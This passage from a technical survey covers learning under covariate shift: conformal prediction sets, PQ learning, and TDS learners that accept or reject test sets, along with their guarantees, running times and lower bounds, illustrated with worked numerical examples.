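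(√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) × √(B/m)

where m is the number of calibration examples and C a constant. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the part without C is 0.03 if B = 1 but 0.30 if B = 10. In their simulations on four public datasets, the share of test inputs covered also varied more from sample to sample when the method used weights to correct for a shift. Their theorems require overlap, so they do not apply to the running example.

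In practice, the learner has to estimate w. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove that this rules out useful guarantees for finite samples, even with overlap. Suppose that a method promises, for every pair of distributions with covariate shift and overlap, that with probability at least 1 − δ its sets miss the true label on at most a share α of test inputs. Then for almost every possible label y,

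(probability that the set for a test input omits y) ≤ α + δ

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets must include almost any given value at least 85% of the time. If labels follow a standard normal distribution regardless of the input, the interval from −1.64 to 1.64 contains 90% of them, but a method with this guarantee would still have to include values around 1,000 in at least 85% of its sets.

This is because, much as with the interleaved grid, the labels can depend on details of the input too fine for any finite sample to reveal. PQ learning achieves a finite-sample guarantee without requiring knowledge of w because it assumes that f belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, which excludes such labeling rules.

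Qiu and colleagues give a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. Their method estimates both the density ratio and the chance of missing the true label at each input, and combines them so that errors in one partly compensate for errors in the other. It then chooses the smallest sets for which an upper confidence limit on the miss rate stays below α. The actual confidence approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows, if the estimates converge fast enough. They applied the method to predicting HIV risk in South Africa, with training data from urban and rural communities and test data from communities on the edges of cities. The method also requires a bounded density ratio, so it gives no guarantee for the inputs beyond 1.

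## Learners that accept or reject the whole test set

A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model may need one answer before it starts: does the model work on this hospital's patients or not? Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a type of learner that gives such an answer. A TDS learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier h. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

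- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, then err_Q(h) ≤ ε.
- *Completeness*: if Q equals P, the learner accepts.

Q may be any distribution, and the true function f belongs to a known class H. Most of the algorithms below also require P to be a known distribution, such as a Gaussian.

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when P and Q are the same, so a TDS learner may reject a test set even if the shift is harmless. In the running example with a true threshold at 0.5, a threshold learner makes almost no test errors, but a TDS learner may reject the test set because a fifth of it lies beyond 1. A learner could even reject whenever it detects any difference between P and Q, but testing for every possible difference requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Efficient TDS learners check only the properties of the test sample that matter for functions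 in H, so they also accept many harmless shifts.

A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner if it rejects the whole test set whenever it would reject too many individual inputs.

### Checking a region

For thresholds, the learner can decide whether to accept with a simple check. Suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 0.498 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.503. Every threshold that fits the training data switches from 0 to 1 between these two inputs, so two such thresholds can disagree only there. The learner counts the test inputs in this *disagreement region* and accepts the test set if there are few. The true function is one of the thresholds that fit, so all of the learner's errors lie in this region, whatever Q is.

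In the running example, the region contains 0.4% of test inputs, and the learner accepts the test set. If all training labels are 0, the region includes all inputs beyond 1, and the learner rejects the test set for ε = 0.1.

Klivans and colleagues use the same idea for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Training inputs have n independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true function outputs 1 where v·x is positive, for an unknown vector v of length 1. The algorithm has three steps:

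1. Find a vector u of length 1 that fits the training labels, using enough examples that v is very probably within a distance r = ε^(3/2)/(10√n) of u.
2. For each test input, check whether two vectors within distance r of u would give it different labels.
3. Reject if this happens for more than a share 3ε/4 of the test sample. Otherwise accept, and classify by the sign of u·x.

Soundness follows as it did for thresholds. Completeness requires that Gaussian inputs rarely fall in the disagreement region, which is roughly the set of inputs x where |u·x| is at most r times the length of x. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, r is 0.0003 and a typical input has length 10, so it falls in the region only if u·x is within 0.003 of zero. The probability of this is about 0.25%, far below the 7.5% at which the learner rejects. The learner uses on the order of (n/ε)^(3/2) training examples, up to logarithmic factors,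 and runs in polynomial time.

The labels of these half-spaces depend only on the direction of an input. If someone multiplied every test input by 1,000, the test inputs would lie where the training density is vanishingly small, but the learner would make the same decision as before. It would reject inputs close to the training data if too many of them lay near the boundary. (As in the earlier Gaussian examples, q0 = 0 and the difficulty lies in the density ratio.)

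### Checking moments

The region check fails for half-spaces whose boundary lies far from the origin. With 100 features and a boundary at distance 10, a training input lies beyond the boundary with probability about 10⁻²³, so all training labels are the same and give no information about the boundary's direction. Any test input of length 10 or more could lie beyond the boundary, and about half of all Gaussian inputs are that long. The learner would therefore reject even if Q were equal to P.

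In this case, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues gives every input the common label and checks that test inputs rarely lie far out in any direction. For the check, it computes the test sample's *moments* up to a degree of order log(1/ε). A moment is the average of a product of features, such as x₁²x₂². The algorithm rejects the test set if any moment differs noticeably from its Gaussian value.

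The degree-4 moments determine the average of (v·x)⁴ for every direction v. If they match those of a standard normal distribution, this average is 3, so at most 3/10⁴ of test inputs can have v·x ≥ 10. The constant classifier is therefore wrong on at most 0.03% of the test sample, whatever the direction of the boundary.

If both labels are common enough in training, the algorithm instead estimates the boundary accurately and checks the disagreement region. The total running time is n^O(log 1/ε), where O hides a constant factor in the exponent. With 100 features, there are already 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

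This running time may be hard to improve much. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves lower bounds for *statistical query* algorithms, such as gradient descent and moment methods, which access data only through approximate averages. No such algorithm can TDS-learn general half-spaces in polynomial time without assuming that neither label is too rare. Even with that assumption, these algorithms need time at least n^(log 1/ε), up to lower-order factors in the exponent, for intersections of two general half-spaces. Intersections of k half-spaces through the origin are easier. For fixed k and ε, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in n with a fixed degree, whereas the degree in earlier work increased with k/ε.

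A learner can also use moments to certify other classes. It fits a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels and checks moments of the test sample up to degree 2k. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so if the moments match, its average is the same in training and test. Here the learner checks the test sample itself, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues derived a transfer inequality for polynomials from assumptions about Q.

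The true function f is usually not a polynomial, so the proof requires two polynomials with p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) everywhere. At every input,

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_low)² + 2(p_up − p_low)²

Both terms on the right are polynomials, so if their averages are small in training, they are also small on the test sample. The polynomials p_low and p_up must exist, but the learner doesn't need to find them. For decision trees of size s with features uniform on −1 and 1, this method takes time n^O(log(s/ε)).

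If no function in H is perfect, the proven bound on test error is 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. For λ = 0.01, this bound exceeds 0.32. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable because completeness concerns only the inputs, so the learner must accept when Q equals P even if every test label is flipped.

Most of this work concerns classification by half-spaces, trees and formulas. In 2025, Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Lee and Stavropoulos extended TDS learning to neural networks.

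### Accepting moderate shift

A few extreme inputs can make a moment-matching learner reject the whole test set. Replacing one test input in a million with an input whose first feature is 100 raises the average of x₁⁴ from 3 to about 103. The learner then rejects the test set, even though the replaced inputs could add at most 0.000001 to the test error.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the check and removes outliers. It requires only that for every polynomial p of degree at most k, the mean of p(x)² over test inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its mean over training inputs, which limits the amplification factor of these polynomials. If some polynomial breaks the limit, the algorithm finds a cut-off τ such that nearly all test inputs with p(x)² > τ are outliers. It then rejects everything in that region and repeats.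 In the example, p could be x₁², because very few Gaussian inputs have a first feature near 100.

The result is a set A of accepted inputs. For any chosen α between 0 and 1, it satisfies two inequalities with high probability:

(mean of p(x)² over test inputs, with rejected inputs counted as 0) ≤ (200/α) × (mean of p(x)² under P)

rej_P ≤ α × TV(P, Q) + ε/2

A smaller α means fewer rejections of training-like inputs but more amplification. Both inequalities hold for every Q.

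A PQ learner can use A directly. A TDS learner can accept the test set if A excludes few of its inputs, so it tolerates any shift with a total variation distance up to order ε. In the running example this distance is 0.2, so for ε = 0.01 the guarantee still does not require the learner to accept.

For half-spaces with Gaussian training inputs, both learners take time n^O(log 1/ε). All earlier PQ algorithms for this problem needed time exponential in some power of n. When the labels need not fit a half-space perfectly, the exponent of n is about 1/ε⁴ for PQ learning and 1/ε² for tolerant TDS learning, so neither is practical for small ε.

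### Filtering with the classifier's own output

The polynomials p_low and p_up must have a small mean *squared* gap under P, which can require a very high degree. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that a small mean gap is enough for PQ learning. Their algorithm first learns a classifier h from the training data. For low-degree polynomials p that are never negative, it then compares the averages of h(x)p(x) and (1 − h(x))p(x) between training and test. (Averages of this kind are called Chow parameters.)

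The average over the accepted test inputs may be at most R times the training average. If it is larger, some region has more than R times as much probability under the remaining test distribution as under the training distribution P. The algorithm rejects that region and repeats. The rejected regions have a total test probability of at most 1, so their total training probability is at most about 1/R.

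To see why this limits test errors, consider inputs where h outputs 1 and f outputs 0. There h(x)(1 − f(x)) equals 1, and everywhere

h(x)(1 − f(x)) ≤ h(x)(1 − p_low(x))

The polynomial 1 − p_low is never negative, because p_low ≤ f ≤ 1, so the average of the right-hand side over accepted test inputs is at most about R times its training average. The training average exceeds the training probability of this kind of mistake by at most the mean gap. The same argument with p_up covers inputs where h outputs 0 and f outputs 1. The error on accepted test inputs is therefore at most about R times the training error.

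With R = 1/η, the learner rejects at most a share η of training-like inputs, and

err_Q ≤ λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε

where err_Q counts errors on accepted inputs, opt is the smallest training error in H, and λ_P and λ_Q are the training and test errors of the function that achieves the joint error. If λ_P, λ_Q and opt are all 0.01 and η is 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.21 + ε. For a similar case, Rejectron's theorem allowed an error of 0.30 and a rejection rate of 0.57. However, Rejectron works for any P, while this algorithm requires a known P under which polynomials are not dominated by rare, extreme values.

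The time savings can be exponential. These are the running times of PQ learning for a constant error and rejection rate:

| Class | Training inputs | Earlier algorithms | Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a polynomial of degree 2 | Uniform on −1 and 1 | 2^O(n) | Polynomial in n |
| Sign of a polynomial of constant degree | Gaussian | Exponential in a power of n | Polynomial in n |
| Functions of a constant number of half-spaces | Log-concave | None | Polynomial in n |
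| ORs of conjunctions (DNF formulas) of size s | Uniform on −1 and 1 | n^(√s), up to logarithms in the exponent | n^O(log² s) |

### From rejecting a test set to rejecting inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole test set, though it seems much cruder, is computationally no easier than rejecting individual inputs if the learner must work for every training distribution. Any efficient TDS learner that meets this requirement can be turned into an efficient PQ learner.

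The proof uses the learner's decision about the whole set to get information about single inputs. Suppose the TDS learner uses m test inputs and accepts with probability at least 0.99 if they come from P, but at most 0.98 if they come from Q. The proof starts with m inputs from P and replaces them one at a time with inputs from Q. The probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.01 over the m replacements, so some single replacement lowers it by at least 0.01/m. With suitable inputs fixed in the other m − 1 positions and a new input x in the remaining one, the learner is therefore more likely to accept if x comes from P than if x comes from Q. The difference is at least 0.01/m, which is one in a million for m = 10,000.

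Combining many of these weak distinguishers gives a strong one. Each input passes through a long series of them and moves one step to the right whenever the learner accepts. After T rounds, the average positions of inputs from P and from Q differ by order T/m, while random variation is of order √T. The two groups therefore separate after about m² rounds.

Ordinary boosting methods change the weights of the inputs between rounds, so if the TDS learner accepts after a change, its classifier is accurate only for the new weights. The algorithm instead divides the inputs into regions and runs the learner separately on the training and test inputs in each region. It stops dividing a region in three cases. If the learner accepts, the algorithm uses the learner's classifier there. If hardly any training inputs reach the region, the algorithm rejects all inputs there. If hardly any test inputs reach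 it, the algorithm can give any answer there.

In the running example, with intervals as the class and a true function that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, a TDS learner would reject the whole test set because of the inputs beyond 1. The PQ learner would reject only those inputs. But for m = 10,000, the construction needs more than 100 million rounds, so its value is theoretical.

The equivalence means that Kalai and Kanade's hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. For arbitrary P, TDS learning of half-spaces with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning of intersections of about 1/ε half-spaces, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. Assuming a margin, meaning that every input lies some distance from the boundary, probably does not help. Conjunctions are half-spaces with a margin, and an efficient TDS learner for them would solve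 the open problem of PAC-learning DNF formulas. These reductions suggest, but do not prove, that efficient algorithms need assumptions such as Gaussian training inputs.

### Asking for labels

The same paper shows that the learner can avoid this hardness if it may choose inputs and ask for their labels before seeing any test inputs. For a half-space through the origin, the learner draws random Gaussian points and asks for their labels. It adds up the points with label 1, subtracts those with label 0, and divides by the number of points. With suitable scaling, the result u is close to the true vector v.

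If all inputs are scaled to length 1 and u is within γ/3 of v, then u·x and v·x have the same sign whenever |u·x| is at least 2γ/3. The learner answers on inputs that meet this threshold and rejects the others. If many training inputs lie too close to the boundary, a linear change of coordinates moves some of them farther away. The learner repeats the procedure on the inputs it has not yet accepted, until few training inputs remain. The running time is polynomial for every P and Q, and with high probability every answer the learner gives is correct.

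This changes the problem because the learner can now obtain labels outside the training support. In the running example, it could ask for the label at 1.1, and the lower bound of q0/2 would no longer apply. The queries may be impractical, however. With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the algorithm as stated makes over a billion queries per round. Random Gaussian points also may not be meaningful inputs. If the inputs are medical images, most such points look like noise, and no doctor could label them.

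### When samples are the obstacle

The hardness of half-spaces is computational. With unlimited time, a learner could fit the training labels, estimate the discrepancy from a moderate number of samples, and accept the test set if the discrepancy is small. Its error would then be at most 2λ + ε. But all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for half-spaces.

For other classes, the obstacle is the number of samples needed. In their 2023 paper, Klivans and colleagues prove this for convex sets, where f outputs 1 inside an unknown convex set and 0 outside. When the training inputs are Gaussian and the number of features n is large, any TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04n) training or test inputs, which is about a trillion for n = 1,000. Ordinary PAC learning of convex sets takes time exponential in only about √n.

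This can happen, for example, when Q is uniform on a huge but finite set of points drawn in advance from P. A test sample from Q looks exactly like a sample from P until it is large enough to contain repeated points. In high dimension, a hyperplane can cut off any one of the points in Q's support without removing the others or a noticeable share of P. Cutting off all of them leaves a convex set that contains practically every training input but no test input.

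The learner receives only training labels of 1 and a test sample that looks as if it came from P. It would receive the same data if Q were equal to P and the true set were the whole space. In that case, it would have to accept the test set and predict 1 almost everywhere. It therefore does the same here, and is wrong on nearly every test input.

Stavropoulos gives a more general account of the number of samples needed. He replaces the soundness condition with the requirement that the shift multiaccuracy error be at most ε. He proves that an agnostic learner and a test of whether functions in H can distinguish Q from P together suffice for TDS learning. Conversely, a TDS learner can perform such a test. The number of samples therefore depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of H, which measures how well its functions can match random labels on a sample. In the construction above, convex sets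 can match any labels on an enormous number of points, because a convex set can be chosen to cut off any subset of them.

The new condition also affects computing time. For half-spaces with Gaussian inputs, reaching opt is known to be hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can get within a factor c of opt for any constant c > 1. The usual agnostic guarantee allows an error of three times opt even without shift, so this hardness does not carry over to TDS learning. It does carry over under the new condition, because a learner that meets the condition can be used to build an agnostic learner. Stavropoulos obtains a lower bound of n^Ω(1/ε) for statistical query algorithms, where Ω hides a constant factor. The best known algorithm takes about n^(1/ε²) time, which leaves a gap between the two bounds.

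### A practical test for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan's *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) applies a similar idea to models in practical use. It trains a group of classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the test inputs, much as Rejectron searches for a function that fits the training labels but contradicts the current classifier. Unusually strong disagreement on the test inputs suggests harmful shift.

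Such a test can limit false alarms (completeness), but it does not guarantee soundness. Training may fail to find classifiers that disagree even if they exist, so the absence of an alarm does not bound the test error. An alarm also does not prove that the model is wrong. In the running example, flexible classifiers can easily disagree beyond 1 even if the model in use has found the true threshold at 0.5 and makes no mistakes there.
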